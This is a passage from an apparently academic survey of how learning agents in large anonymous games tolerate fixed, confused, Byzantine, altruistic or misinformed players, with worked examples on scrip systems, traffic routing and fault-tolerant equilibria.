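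In Ferraioli and Penna's construction, the players are arranged in a line, and each has a firm reason to choose one action only when everyone ahead of it does so. A bad order of updating then amplifies the effect of a mistake. They show that play still converges if *p* is small enough relative to the size of the game and the schedule of updates. Kash and colleagues' theorem avoids the problem because no player in a large anonymous game holds a position like the front of the line.

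### Steady mixtures and independent choices

Stage learners can cope with a fixed player who randomises, because they average payoffs over many rounds. Randomising can harm other types of learner in a way that repeating one action does not.

*On the Fragility of Efficiency* compares a "stubborn" player, who repeats one action, with a "confused" player, who picks uniformly at random every round. Each learner in this study remembers an action and the payoff it gave. If the payoff changes, the learner usually becomes discontent and starts choosing at random too. A stubborn player lets the others settle, though perhaps on a poor outcome. A confused player keeps changing the others' payoffs, so in the long run they are all discontent and the group plays every combination of actions equally often. The error-counting argument therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as on the game.

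Kash and colleagues also ask that fixed players draw their actions independently. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies language-model agents in financial markets, gives a formula that explains why this might matter. If each of *N* agents has random deviations with variance σ², and *c* is the average correlation between two agents' deviations, then the average deviation has variance

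(1 − *c*)σ²/*N* + *c*σ².

Only the first term vanishes as the population grows. Suppose that 1,000 fixed players each choose A half of the time. If they choose independently, the share choosing A typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points from round to round. With a correlation of only 0.1, it varies by about 16 points, and increasing the number of fixed players to a million would barely reduce that variation.

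Suppose that 20 percent of the population in the three-action game are fixed players who choose A or C with equal probability. If they choose independently, about 10 percent of the population plays A at any time, and the learners stay at C. If all the fixed players instead follow a single coin toss at the start of each stage, 20 percent of the population plays A in half of the stages. This is more than one sixth, so the learners move to B for the following stage. As a result, they play B about half of the time.

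Correlation lowers the limit from one third to one sixth, the same as for fixed players who always choose A. It cannot lower the limit further, because even if every fixed player chooses A, C remains the best reply as long as fixed players make up less than a sixth of the population. The argument therefore does not need fixed players to be independent. The error budget already assumes that they choose the most damaging action, so it also covers correlated players, provided they do not change during a stage.

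If the fixed players tossed the common coin every round, the learners would no longer face a constant population, and this case would need the separate proof for agents who change strategy within a stage. The learners would also all sample the same run of tosses, so an unlucky run could mislead most of them at once, whereas independent sampling errors affect only a small and predictable fraction.

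### Whose equilibrium the learners reach

When 4.7 percent of the population always plays A, the learners settle on C and earn about 0.57 each. The fixed players earn nothing but could also earn 0.57 by switching to C, so the population has reached only an approximate equilibrium. If every agent instead played A with probability 0.047 and C otherwise, each could gain only about 0.027 by changing strategy. In the actual population, only the fixed players can gain by switching, but each could gain about twenty times that amount.

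Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, define a notion that fits this situation better, the (ε, δ)-weak approximate Nash equilibrium, in which at most a fraction δ of the players can gain more than ε by changing strategy. (Their ε is a payoff, not an exploration rate.) They introduced it to study how hard equilibria are to compute, but it also describes a population in which most agents have learned well and a few have not. Here δ is the share of fixed players, 4.7 percent, and ε can be zero if the learners neither explore nor make mistakes.

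Fixed players lower the learners' payoffs even when the learners' own choices do not change. The theorem's guarantee about what they learn to do does not extend to these payoffs. Without fixed players, the learners would earn 0.6 at C, and each additional percent of the population on A lowers this by 0.006.

When more than one sixth of the population is fixed on A, the learners still settle, but on B. At 20 percent, B earns them 0.52 and C would earn 0.48, so they have no reason to switch. But everyone playing B is not an equilibrium of the original game, because C is the best reply to B. The learners have reached an equilibrium of a different game, in which the fixed players are part of the environment.

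In *Robustness of Stochastic Learning Dynamics to Player Heterogeneity in Games*, Jaleel, Abbas and Shamma (2019) usefully define an outcome as robust to an unusual player if it still explains the long-run behaviour of all the other players. They apply this definition to a single stubborn or confused player, but it also extends to many such players. By this standard, C is robust when 10 percent of the population always plays A, but not when 20 percent does.

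In congestion problems, learners can sometimes completely cancel out the effect of the fixed players. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023) considers two routes used by informed drivers, who respond to travel times, and uninformed drivers, who split between the routes in fixed proportions. Each share of informed drivers has a single equilibrium, in which no informed driver could save time by switching routes.

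Suppose that the tunnel and the coast road are equally fast when 60 percent of traffic takes the tunnel, and that a fifth of drivers are uninformed and split evenly between the two. The informed drivers can restore the balance if 50 of the remaining 80 percent take the tunnel. If four fifths of drivers were uninformed, the informed drivers could still restore it by all taking the tunnel. Beyond that, too many uninformed drivers are on the coast road, and the tunnel stays faster. This assumes that the informed drivers find their equilibrium, which stage learners who all switch at once would not do. If the informed drivers do find it, the roads can stay balanced even when most drivers are fixed players.

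## Agents that learn toward unexpected aims

A fixed player who takes the coast road two mornings in five will keep doing so however the traffic changes. A driver who likes empty roads will instead learn to take the coast road when the other drivers move to the tunnel, and to leave it if they come back. A learner with an unanticipated utility function can respond in this way to whatever the rest of the population does, and may never settle on one action.

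### Why a few of them count as errors

If only a few agents have unexpected aims, the convergence theorem of Kash and colleagues still holds, even if those agents' play never settles. The theorem allows their wrong actions to change from one stage to the next, as long as each agent keeps the same mixed action within a stage. A stage learner with an unusual aim meets this condition automatically, because it follows the same procedure as everyone else and differs only in what it counts as a payoff.

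In the three-action game, A earns nothing, B does well against A, and C does better than B against B or C. Ordinary learners move to B and then to C, where they stay as long as less than a sixth of the population plays A. Suppose that 4 percent of the population are novelty seekers, who receive 1 if their partner plays a different action from their own and nothing otherwise. Their best reply is the rarest action. Once the ordinary learners are on C, the novelty seekers alternate between A and B, because whichever of the two they leave becomes the rarest.

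The novelty seekers never stop switching, but the share of the population playing A, excluding exploration, never exceeds 4 percent. C is the best reply for ordinary learners in every stage, and their payoff alternates between about 0.58 and 0.6. An analyst who mistook the novelty seekers for agents that always play A would reach the same conclusion about what the ordinary learners learn.

If novelty seekers make up 20 percent of the population, they keep the ordinary learners from settling too. Without exploration or learning mistakes, play soon enters a four-stage cycle.

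| Stage | Ordinary learners play | Novelty seekers play | Share on A | Ordinary learners' best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | 20% | B |
| 2 | B | B | 0% | C |
| 3 | C | A or C, half each | 10% | C |
| 4 | C | B | 0% | C |

The novelty seekers then return to A and the cycle starts again. They split in the third stage because A and C were equally rare in the second, when everyone played B. This population has an equilibrium in which the ordinary learners play C, half of the novelty seekers play A, and the other half play B. But novelty seekers who all switch at once keep overshooting it, as the drivers do when they all move to the faster road.

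### When they become a further type

An analyst who knows what the unusual agents want can treat them as a separate type instead of counting them as errors. In the extension to several types, an agent's payoff depends on its type, its action, and how many agents of each type choose each action. Kash and colleagues apply the sampling step of their proof to each type separately. If best replies converge in this larger game, all but a small fraction of the agents of each type learn to play an approximate equilibrium.

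That equilibrium may not be the one the designer intended. If 20 percent of the population enjoy playing A, the larger game leads the ordinary learners to B rather than C. The agents who enjoy A behave like players fixed on A, so a fixed player can also be described as a type whose best action is the same whatever the others do. If 20 percent are novelty seekers instead, best replies cycle in the larger game, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

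Knowing the type can be useful even when the ordinary learners still end up at C. Suppose 10 percent of the population enjoy playing A. If the analyst counts them as errors, they exceed the budget of 6.7 percent, so the theorem does not cover them. If the analyst includes them as a type instead, they reduce C's advantage over B from 0.2 to 0.08, which still leaves a budget of just under 0.08/2.4, or about 3.3 percent, for everyone else's errors and exploration. In this game, each additional percent of A-lovers uses up a full percent of the budget when counted as errors but only half a percent when included as a type, because the proof has to reserve half the payoff difference for errors of unknown kind but can include the effect of a known type exactly.

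### When everyone is slightly different

Counting deviators works when a few agents have aims very different from the expected one. It does not help when every agent's utility differs slightly from the one the analyst assumed, because every agent then counts as a deviator. The theorem still tolerates these small differences because it allows agents to choose any η-best reply.

If the analyst is wrong by up to 0.03 about how much each agent values each action, an agent's favourite action is still within 0.06 of the best one by the analyst's figures. With η = 0.16, the proof requires learners to find an action within 0.08 of the best one in the actual population. The difference in values can account for 0.06 of this, so learners must sample accurately enough to get within 0.02 of their own favourite. That takes about 16 times as many trials, but the error budget stays the same.

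Kash and colleagues prove their results only for a finite number of types, while utilities that vary continuously across agents would strictly require infinitely many. They believe that their results extend to such cases, for example when each agent's valuation comes from some interval.

In a potential game, players who move one at a time reach an equilibrium if each move improves the mover's payoff. Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2013), in *Dynamics in near-potential games*, study what happens when the payoffs differ slightly from those of a potential game. They measure the distance δ between two games as the largest difference in what a player gains from a single change of action. If the nearest potential game is at distance δ and there are *h* possible combinations of the players' actions, play ends up in the set of *δh*-equilibria, where no player can gain more than *δh* by changing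 action.

In their example, two colleagues can each work, shirk at the office or shirk at home. If both work, each receives 90. If only one works, each receives 48 or −12, depending on where the other shirks. If both shirk, they receive 24 each in different places, but 1 and −1 in the same place. This is not a potential game, because no single function can match both players' gains from switching actions. Suppose that both shirk at the office and then take turns moving between office and home, starting with the one who receives −1, until both are back at the office. The movers' payoffs change by 25, −23, 25 and −23, which add up to 4 rather than the zero required in a potential game. Replacing the payoffs of 1 and −1 with zeros gives a potential game at distance 1.

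There are nine combinations of actions, so the players must reach a 9-equilibrium. The only 9-equilibrium is for both players to work, so a rough approximation of the game is enough to predict the outcome exactly. Candogan and colleagues also consider fictitious play, in which each player responds to how often the other has taken each action in the past. They show that, under fictitious play, each player works at least 88 percent of the time in the long run.

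The bound becomes much weaker as the number of players grows. Ten players with three actions each have 59,049 combinations of actions, so guaranteeing that no player can gain more than 1 would require a potential game within about 0.00002 of the real one. The theorem for large anonymous games has no factor for the number of combinations, but it assumes that each agent has a negligible effect on the others.

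Small changes in payoffs can have large effects in games that are far from any potential game. Candogan and colleagues give this example, in which θ is a very small positive number and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 0 | θ, 2 |

Players who switch one at a time to better actions reach (B, B) and stay there. If the row player's payoff at (B, B) is −θ instead, the row player switches to A and the column player follows. The row player then returns to B, and the column player follows again. Play cycles forever through all four cells, including one where the column player could gain 2 by switching.

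The error-counting argument would also offer little protection here. At (B, B), the row player prefers B to A by only θ, so η must be smaller than θ for best replies to settle. The error budget is proportional to η, so it is almost zero too.

### Altruists and hoarders

Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2007), in *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, examined unexpected aims in more detail two years before they proposed counting them as errors. Their scrip system works like a babysitting cooperative. In each round, one randomly chosen agent wants a service and must pay one dollar of scrip for it. Every other agent can provide the service with some probability, and those who are able decide whether to volunteer. One volunteer provides the service, loses a small utility α and earns the dollar. The agent who asked gains a larger utility γ.

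Ordinary agents value scrip only for the services it buys. Kash and colleagues show that such agents do well with a threshold strategy, volunteering only when they have less than a set amount of money. An agent risks being unable to pay if it has too little, but once it has plenty, it would be working now for a benefit far in the future. In one example with an average of $4 per agent, agents with a low cost of working volunteer until they have $20, while those with three times that cost stop at $13.

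If somebody is always willing to work, the average gain per round is (1 − ζ)(γ − α), where ζ is the share of agents with no money. Adding scrip makes agents better off by lowering ζ, but only up to a point, because agents lower their thresholds when they have more money and can earn it more easily. Beyond a critical amount of scrip, the only equilibrium in threshold strategies is one where everyone has a threshold of zero and nobody works, which Kash and colleagues call a monetary crash. Something similar happened to a babysitting cooperative on Capitol Hill in Washington. At first its members had too few coupons and stayed at home to save them, but after the cooperative issued too many, couples who wanted to go out could not find a sitter.

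Altruists volunteer whether or not the other agent can pay, perhaps because they enjoy helping. If they serve a fraction *a* of requests, the average gain to ordinary agents becomes

*a*γ + (1 − *a*)(1 − ζ)(γ − α).

With γ = 1, α = 0.1 and a tenth of agents out of money, ordinary agents gain 0.81 per round without altruists and about 0.85 when altruists serve a fifth of requests. But with altruists present, ordinary agents spend their scrip more slowly, so each dollar is worth less to them and they save less. Altruists therefore have the same effect as extra money, and enough of them cause a crash. Altruists still provide some service after a crash, but in this example ordinary agents are worse off than without altruists unless altruists serve more than 81 percent of requests.

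Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012), in a longer article under the same main title, calculate how many altruists are enough to guarantee that everyone else stops working. Each agent can serve 1 percent of requests and makes one request a day. An agent gains 1 unit of utility when its request is served, loses 0.1 when it does a job, and values each day at 0.9999 times the day before. Having every future request served is then worth about 10,000. With 1,145 altruists, the probability that none of them can serve a given request is about 0.00001. Having money to pay someone else therefore adds at most about 0.1 to an agent's lifetime utility, no more than what the agent loses by doing one job.

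The number of altruists given by the proof depends on the agents' types but not on the size of the population, although Kash and colleagues also remark that the number needed increases somewhat with the population. In a network of a million agents, 1,145 altruists are about 0.1 percent. Each would have to serve nearly 900 requests a day, which the model permits because it sets no limit on how much one agent can do. Without such a limit, any positive fraction of altruists in an infinite population could serve every request, so the benefit of having money drops abruptly as soon as that fraction exceeds zero. Error counting fails here because no Lipschitz constant can bound such a jump.

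Hoarders want scrip for its own sake and volunteer to work no matter how much they already have. If ten agents out of 100 come to hold $8 each in a system with $200, the other 90 are left with an average of $1.33 instead of $2. More of them run out of money, and those who can still earn it save more. Kash and colleagues prove that hoarders make ordinary agents worse off if the money supply stays the same. But hoarders also prevent a monetary crash, because they are always willing to work for a dollar.

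A designer can offset altruists by removing scrip and hoarders by adding it. Changing the price of a service has the same effect, since doubling the price halves what each agent's money can buy. But the most efficient money supply lies just below the critical amount, where a few unexpected altruists can cause a crash. A designer who wants the system to tolerate them has to give up some efficiency by issuing less scrip.

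Kash and colleagues also show that the designer can infer the agents' thresholds from how money is distributed among them. If three types with thresholds of up to $50 account for the distribution, any other explanation requires at least 47 types. This gives the designer some of the information needed to treat unusual agents as types. They leave open whether a very small group following an arbitrary strategy could change how the whole system behaves.

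### Giving one's own agent a false aim

Software may also learn toward an unexpected aim when its user's own aims are ordinary. Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, consider users who enter their costs or valuations into learning agents, which then play a repeated game for them. The agents are no-regret learners, and each measures its regret by the utility its user entered. A user can do better by entering false values than true ones, because the false values change what the other agents learn.

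In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and the market price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both firms tell their agents the truth, each agent learns to produce 1/6, the price is 2/3 and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm tells its agent that the cost is only 3/8, that agent learns to produce 1/4, the other agent learns to cut its output to 1/8, and the firm that lied earns 1/32. The lying firm produces more than would be most profitable if the other firm's output were fixed, but it gains more from the other firm's cut than it loses by overproducing.

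| Costs entered by the two firms | Output of each | Price | True profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/36 and 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 5/8 | 1/32 and 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 | 1/5 and 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/50 and 1/50 |

The last row is the equilibrium between the users. Each firm does as well as it can given what the other enters, but both earn less than if both had told the truth. Buyers benefit from the lower price.

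In other games, false entries can help both users. In the payoff table with Up and Down, the row player's user can tell the agent that the payoff from Up is 2 higher than it is. The agent then learns to play Up, and both players do better than at the equilibrium, just as they did when the row player always chose Up. Kolumbus and Nisan consider a player with a dominant action, one that is best whatever the others do. They prove that such a player has a reason to misreport whenever committing in advance to some other strategy would lead to a different outcome from the truthful equilibrium, provided the software lets users change enough of the payoffs.

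This incentive exists only if one agent's behaviour noticeably affects what another learns. In a large anonymous game a single agent has no such effect, so a user who enters a false utility gets an agent that plays worse. If a few users misreport anyway, they count towards the error fraction. In a market with two firms, however, one false entry affects half of the agents.

### Misjudging what others want

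Learners can also have the aims the analyst expects but be wrong about each other's. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) shows that even a tiny mistake of this kind can be disastrous. In its model, each member of a large population receives one private signal about an unknown fact, such as the quality of a product. Everyone then repeatedly meets another person at random and sees which of two actions that person takes, such as buying or not buying. Each person's choice depends on their beliefs about the product and their personal taste. If everyone knows how tastes vary across the population, everyone eventually learns the truth.

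A simplified version shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose people buy if their taste for the product plus its quality exceeds zero. Tastes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, but everyone believes the standard deviation is 0.98. The first generation knows the quality is 1, so 84.1 percent of them buy. The second generation sees this figure and assumes the buyers knew the quality. It would expect 84.6 percent to buy at a quality of 1, so it concludes the quality is 0.98. Its own purchases lead the third generation to infer 0.96. The estimate falls to 0.13 after 100 generations and approaches zero whatever the true quality is.

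Frick and colleagues prove a much more general result for people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. For any possible value of the unknown fact, there is an arbitrarily small misperception of others' tastes that eventually makes everyone certain of that value, whether or not it is true. People's beliefs can settle only where the share of people they expect to take each action matches the share they see. But everyone's actions now depend on those same beliefs, so the match no longer depends on the truth, and Frick and colleagues describe the beliefs as "decoupled" from it.

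The error-counting argument assumes that agents learn from their own payoffs, but Frick and colleagues' agents never observe how well their choices turned out, as when the health effects of a product take decades to appear. A stage learner receives new payoffs in every stage and does not need to know why others act as they do, so it cannot misinterpret their actions. Frick and colleagues also assume that everyone shares the misperception, so the agents who misperceive would exceed a small error fraction.

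Frick and colleagues find less extreme effects for a broad class of taste distributions, where beliefs still vary with the truth, but only in a limited number of steps. If the unknown fact can take only finitely many values, people learn it correctly as long as the misperception is below some threshold, which shrinks towards zero as the number of possible values grows. Learning may therefore become more reliable if people answer a simpler question, such as whether a product is safe rather than exactly how safe it is. Earlier models, in which people act one after another, were robust to small misperceptions. Frick and colleagues attribute this to an assumption that keeps beliefs tied to the truth, and show that these models can become fragile without it.

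Recent work finds similar problems with other small mistakes. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026), people are slightly wrong about how they come to observe others. When they see no earlier choice, they may take this as evidence that someone made a particular choice, and arbitrarily small errors of this kind can prevent learning. No single bound on the error therefore guarantees learning for every way of observing others, though any particular one may still tolerate small errors. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study information that people pass along in chains. If recipients are even slightly unsure how often messages change on the way, they cannot learn from long chains, however many independent sources they have.

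Misjudging others can also help. *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues showing that, for a certain class of signals, people who slightly underestimate the accuracy of others' private information can learn efficiently where people with correct beliefs would not. A plausible reason is that underestimating others' information makes people rely more on their own, so their actions reveal more of it.

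Frick and colleagues contrast their result with the case of a single person who keeps receiving direct evidence, misreads it slightly and ends up only slightly wrong. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a person can blame either themselves or their circumstances for what happens, and the data rule out neither explanation. The person settles on blaming circumstances if their understanding is otherwise correct, but on blaming themselves if it contains an error, however small. Direct evidence may therefore not be enough for someone who interprets it through a theory. Stage learners have no such theory because they only compare the average payoffs of their actions.

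Players who rely on a theory of their payoffs can also get stuck, because they see results only for the actions they take. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, study players who adjust their strategies while a shared platform estimates an unknown feature of the game from their payoffs. For example, if the players are firms and two possible demand curves cross at their current output, the price is the same under both curves, so the platform cannot tell which is right. The firms may then settle on an output that would not be an equilibrium if they knew the true curve.

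Wu and colleagues find that trying nearby strategies is enough to correct this if each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, because a strategy no worse than its neighbours is then also the best overall. Stage learners do not need concave payoffs, because they try every action in every stage. This requires a finite number of actions, and the stages must become longer as that number grows.

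## Adversaries and the number of deviators a large game tolerates

A driver who likes empty roads may change routes between stages but behaves the same way throughout each stage, so that driver can count as a mistaken learner in the convergence theorem. A Byzantine agent can change its behaviour during a stage. For example, it could take the coast road for a hundred mornings, see how the other drivers respond, and then switch to the tunnel. In 2009 Kash and colleagues acknowledged that such agents "do not fit as neatly into our framework". They expected a few of them to do little harm, because learners randomise their choices, but gave no proof. Their 2011 article gives a proof that relies mainly on the continuity of payoffs.

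### Why switching every round gains little

Suppose a fraction β of the population is Byzantine. In any round, these agents can move the distribution of actions by a distance of at most 2β, which changes any action's expected payoff by at most 2*K*β. Lemma 5.3 of Kash and colleagues requires β to be less than η/(6*K*), which keeps that change below η/3.

If an action is worse than the best reply by more than η, the Byzantine agents can lower the best reply's apparent payoff by less than η/3 and raise the bad action's by less than η/3. The bad action therefore still looks worse by more than η/3, and a learner whose stage is long enough will almost always notice the difference.

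This bound holds in every round, so it also holds for the average over whichever rounds a learner played a given action. Byzantine agents cannot get around it by guessing when learners will explore or by coordinating their own moves. The lemma also covers fixed players who all choose their actions by a shared coin toss each round, as long as there are few enough of them.

In the three-action game, with η = 0.16 and *K* = 0.3, the lemma allows 0.16/1.8, or about 8.9 percent, of the population to be Byzantine. The error budget for fixed players allowed only 6.7 percent. But a Byzantine agent can behave like a fixed player, so learners who tolerate 8.9 percent of adversaries also tolerate 8.9 percent of fixed players, and the higher figure does not mean that adversaries are easier to tolerate.

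The figures differ because they come from separate lemmas, which allow different amounts of payoff distortion. The condition with 8*K* lets deviators distort each payoff by up to η/4, which leaves learners a difference of η/2 to detect. The condition with 6*K* allows distortions of up to η/3 and leaves a difference of η/3, which takes about 2.25 times as many trials to detect.

The 8.9 percent limit also does not allow for learners' mistakes and exploration. In the convergence proof these can use up half of η, so learners must find an η/2-best reply to the population they would face without the Byzantine agents. Replacing η with η/2 in the lemma halves the limit to about 4.4 percent, close to the 4.7 percent of fixed players that the budget allowed alongside 2 percent of exploration and mistakes.

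The true limit in this game is again one sixth, because adversaries do the most damage to C by playing A, and they cannot put more than their own share of the population on A. Their freedom to switch matters only above that limit. If 20 percent of the population always plays A, the learners settle on B and earn 0.52. If that 20 percent are adversaries, they can play A whenever the learners play C, and B whenever the learners play B. The learners then switch actions after every stage, always to the one that has just stopped being better, and earn only 0.44 on average.

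### Equilibria that withstand deviators

Lemma 5.3 concerns learners approaching an equilibrium. Separate work covers how many deviators an equilibrium can withstand once the agents are playing it. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in *Large Games*, define a *t*-fault-tolerant equilibrium as one in which every player's strategy remains optimal even if up to *t* others deviate in any way. A Nash equilibrium guarantees this only for *t* = 0. In a game with *n* players, an equilibrium in dominant strategies is (*n* − 1)-fault-tolerant, because each player's action is best whatever everyone else does.

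Most equilibria lie somewhere in between, and many withstand deviators only approximately. In a (*t*, ε)-fault-tolerant equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies, whatever any *t* other players do, as long as the rest keep to their strategies.

Gradwohl and Kalai illustrate this with a pandemic game. Each person either stays at home, for a fixed payoff, or goes out, for a payoff of 1 minus the share of the others who are out. Suppose the fixed payoff is 0.5 and each person faces 1,000 others. If everyone decides by tossing a coin, the average payoff from going out is also 0.5, so nobody can gain by choosing differently.

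If 40 of the others always go out instead, the expected share rises to 52 percent and the expected payoff from going out is 0.48. Someone who still tosses a coin expects 0.49 and could gain 0.01 by staying at home. If the 40 always stay at home, the coin-tosser could gain 0.01 by going out. The equilibrium is therefore (40, 0.01)-fault-tolerant. It is not even 1-fault-tolerant in the exact sense, because a single person who always goes out makes staying at home very slightly better.

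With 10,000 others, it would take 400 deviators to create the same gain. Gradwohl and Kalai say that a game has low strategic sensitivity if no player can change another's payoff by much. In the pandemic game with 1,000 others, one person's choice changes another's payoff by at most 0.001. They report a general result from *Fault tolerance in large games* (Gradwohl and Reingold, 2014) that every Nash equilibrium of a game with low strategic sensitivity is (*t*, ε)-fault-tolerant for some *t* that grows in proportion to the number of players.

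The reasoning resembles that of Lemma 5.3. If one player can change a payoff by at most δ, then *t* deviators can change it by at most *t*δ, and the difference between two actions' payoffs by at most 2*t*δ. When δ shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, the number of deviators needed to create a given gain grows in proportion to *n*. Kash and colleagues took their definition of stability from an early version of Gradwohl and Reingold's work. There, Gradwohl and Reingold called an equilibrium stable if the other agents' payoffs changed only slightly when a small fraction of agents changed strategy. Kash and colleagues extended the definition from single equilibria to whole games by requiring this condition to hold at every possible distribution of actions. The extended definition suits learners because they may pass through several distributions before they settle.

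### When one person can have a large effect

Gradwohl and Reingold also studied anonymous games in which a single player can greatly change others' payoffs. They proved that such a game has at least one (*t*, ε)-fault-tolerant equilibrium in which *t* grows in proportion to √*n*.

A change to the pandemic game shows how this can happen. Suppose going out gives a payoff of 1 if no more than half of the others are out, and 0 otherwise. One extra person going out can now reduce the payoff of everyone who is out from 1 to 0. But if all players decide by tossing very nearly fair coins, the number who go out among 10,000 people varies by chance with a standard deviation of 50. Five deviators who always go out raise the expected number by only 2.5. This lowers the probability that going out gives a payoff of 1 by about two percentage points, and a coin-tosser could gain about 0.01 by staying at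 home. Among a million people the standard deviation is 500, so it takes about 50 deviators to have the same effect.

| Number of others | Deviators tolerated when the payoff falls gradually | Deviators tolerated when the payoff drops at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 50 |

The table assumes that players accept a possible gain of about 0.01. In the right-hand column, a population a hundred times larger tolerates only ten times as many deviators, so the tolerated share shrinks. The error budget lets an analyst set aside a fixed percentage of the population for deviators, but a guarantee of this kind would not.

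The result also guarantees only that at least one such equilibrium exists. The game with the sudden drop also has an equilibrium in which 5,001 of 10,001 people always go out and the rest always stay at home. If one more person goes out, everyone who was already out receives nothing and could gain 0.5 by staying at home. This equilibrium therefore tolerates no deviators, unlike the coin-tossing equilibrium, which is protected by the randomness of its players' choices.

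### Counting defectors

Kalai (2020), in *Viable Nash Equilibria*, measures exact tolerance by a defection index, the smallest number of players whose deviations can make another player's equilibrium strategy stop being a best reply. This index is one more than the resilience that Kalai and Kalai measure. When 100 agents all play C in the three-action game, the index is therefore 17.

In one of Kalai's examples, 200 million people each choose a language and receive one unit of payoff for every other person who chooses the same one. The equilibrium in which everyone speaks English has an index of 100 million. In another, the police question 36 suspects separately. All go free if nobody confesses, but if anyone does, those who confess get three years in prison and the others get ten. The equilibrium in which all stay silent gives everyone the best outcome, yet its index is 1, because a suspect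 who expects even one other to confess does better by confessing too.

The index can also be 1 when the whole group depends on one person. If a boss chooses an option and the subordinates want to match it, a single deviation by the boss changes every subordinate's best reply. Adding players does not make an equilibrium tolerate more deviators if one player keeps that much influence.

However, the index does not measure how much anyone stands to gain. Kalai points out that it would still be 1 if confessing shortened the sentence by an hour instead of seven years. It is also 1 if the 200 million people choose between English and Spanish by tossing coins. If one person instead chooses Spanish with probability two thirds, Spanish becomes the better choice for everyone else, but switching to it from a coin toss gains each of them only a sixth of a match on average, when they already expect about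 100 million. An approximate version of the index, which leaves out gains below ε, avoids this problem.

The index also reflects the most exposed player. If everyone in a large group speaks to everyone else, the outcome where they all speak English has an index of about half the group's size. Adding a newcomer who speaks to only one member lowers the index to 1, although almost nothing changes for the others.

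These measures come from distributed computing, where programs must keep working when some processors fail. Kalai credits Eliaz with introducing fault-tolerant Nash equilibria in 2002. Eliaz considered a planner who designs rules for a group in which up to *k* players are faulty, but who does not know which ones. The planner can rely on an equilibrium whose defection index is greater than *k*.

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern studied a related problem in 2006, for groups that share secrets or compute something together. They added a requirement about payoffs. In Halpern's account, a set of strategies is *t*-immune if no player who follows it is worse off when up to *t* others deviate. A fault-tolerant equilibrium need not have this property, because it requires only that each player's strategy remain the best choice when others deviate. If 40 million English speakers switch to Spanish,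 English remains the best choice for the other 160 million, but each of them loses 40 million matches.

### When every choice may bring regret

When actions have costs, there may be no strategy that stays exactly optimal whatever the deviators do. In *Regret-freedom isn't free*, Wong, Levy and colleagues study networks of computers in which every message has a cost and some computers may be Byzantine. They use (*k*, *t*)-robustness, a standard developed by Abraham and colleagues. It requires *t*-immunity, and that no coalition of up to *k* rational players can gain by deviating, whichever *t* players are Byzantine and whatever those players do. Wong and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in which the computers do anything useful meets this standard.

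The proof is short. In any useful equilibrium, some computer must send a message before it has received one. If the recipient has already crashed, the sender would have done better not to send it, because sending lowers its utility and no other computer can tell whether it sent the message. Wong and colleagues compare sending the message to buying car insurance, which is a waste of money in hindsight if nobody steals the car.

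Knowing which computers are Byzantine would not help much, because an equilibrium could then meet the standard only if rational computers never communicated with them. If the Byzantine computers crash at the start, knowing how they behave but not which they are would not help.

Wong and colleagues propose that rational players should instead choose their best strategy given what they expect of the Byzantine players. They might prepare for the worst case or assign probabilities to different kinds of failure. In one of their games, a computer benefits in each round that enough others send it a message. It sends messages to every computer that has never failed to send it one, and stops sending altogether if more than *t* computers have failed to.

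Suppose there are ten computers, up to two of which are Byzantine. Each needs messages from seven others and values each round at 0.9 times the previous one. By the formula of Wong and colleagues, this strategy is an equilibrium among players who prepare for the worst if the benefit is at least about 20 times the cost of a message. A player might still regret sending some messages, but sending fewer could not have improved its worst case.

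The impossibility result concerns exact optimality. If sending a message reduces a player's utility only slightly, the regret from messaging a crashed computer is also small and is compatible with a (*t*, ε)-fault-tolerant equilibrium. Approximate tolerance is thus a more realistic aim than exact tolerance, both in large games and in networks where such losses are small.

### When people respond to the same news

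Large games often have another kind of robustness, which Gradwohl and Kalai call hindsight stability. It means that players would probably gain little by changing their choices even after seeing what everyone else did. In the pandemic game with 1,000 other coin-tossers, the share who go out is within five percentage points of one half more than 99.8 percent of the time, so hardly anyone would have a good reason to reconsider.

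The proofs of this property assume that the players' types, meaning their private preferences and information, are independent. Gradwohl and Kalai give an example in which they are not. A television programme tonight is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a one-third chance of being indifferent to television, in which case the payoffs are the same as before. The others know whether the programme is good, and go out only if it is bad.

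With a large population, about two thirds of people stay at home if the programme is good. The payoff from going out is then at least about two thirds, so the people who are indifferent to television should go out. If the programme is bad, at least about two thirds of people are out, the payoff from going out is at most about one third, and the indifferent people should stay at home. They do not know whether the programme is good or bad, so whatever they choose, in one of the two cases they could have gained at least about a sixth by choosing differently. A larger population does not help, because the viewers all respond to the same programme.

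Fault tolerance does not require deviators to act independently, because its definition does not restrict how they behave. But if the same news causes a tenth of the population to deviate one day in ten, *t* must be large enough to include all of them. If they acted independently, only 1 percent of the population would deviate on a typical day.

Repetition can sometimes remove the problem. Gradwohl and Kalai describe work by Kalai and Shmaya on large games that people play repeatedly without their types changing. If the programme is a daily series of steady quality and everyone can see how many people went out the day before, players learn to predict the next day's number. After enough days, hardly anyone would want to change their choice in hindsight.

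### Why learners may never get there

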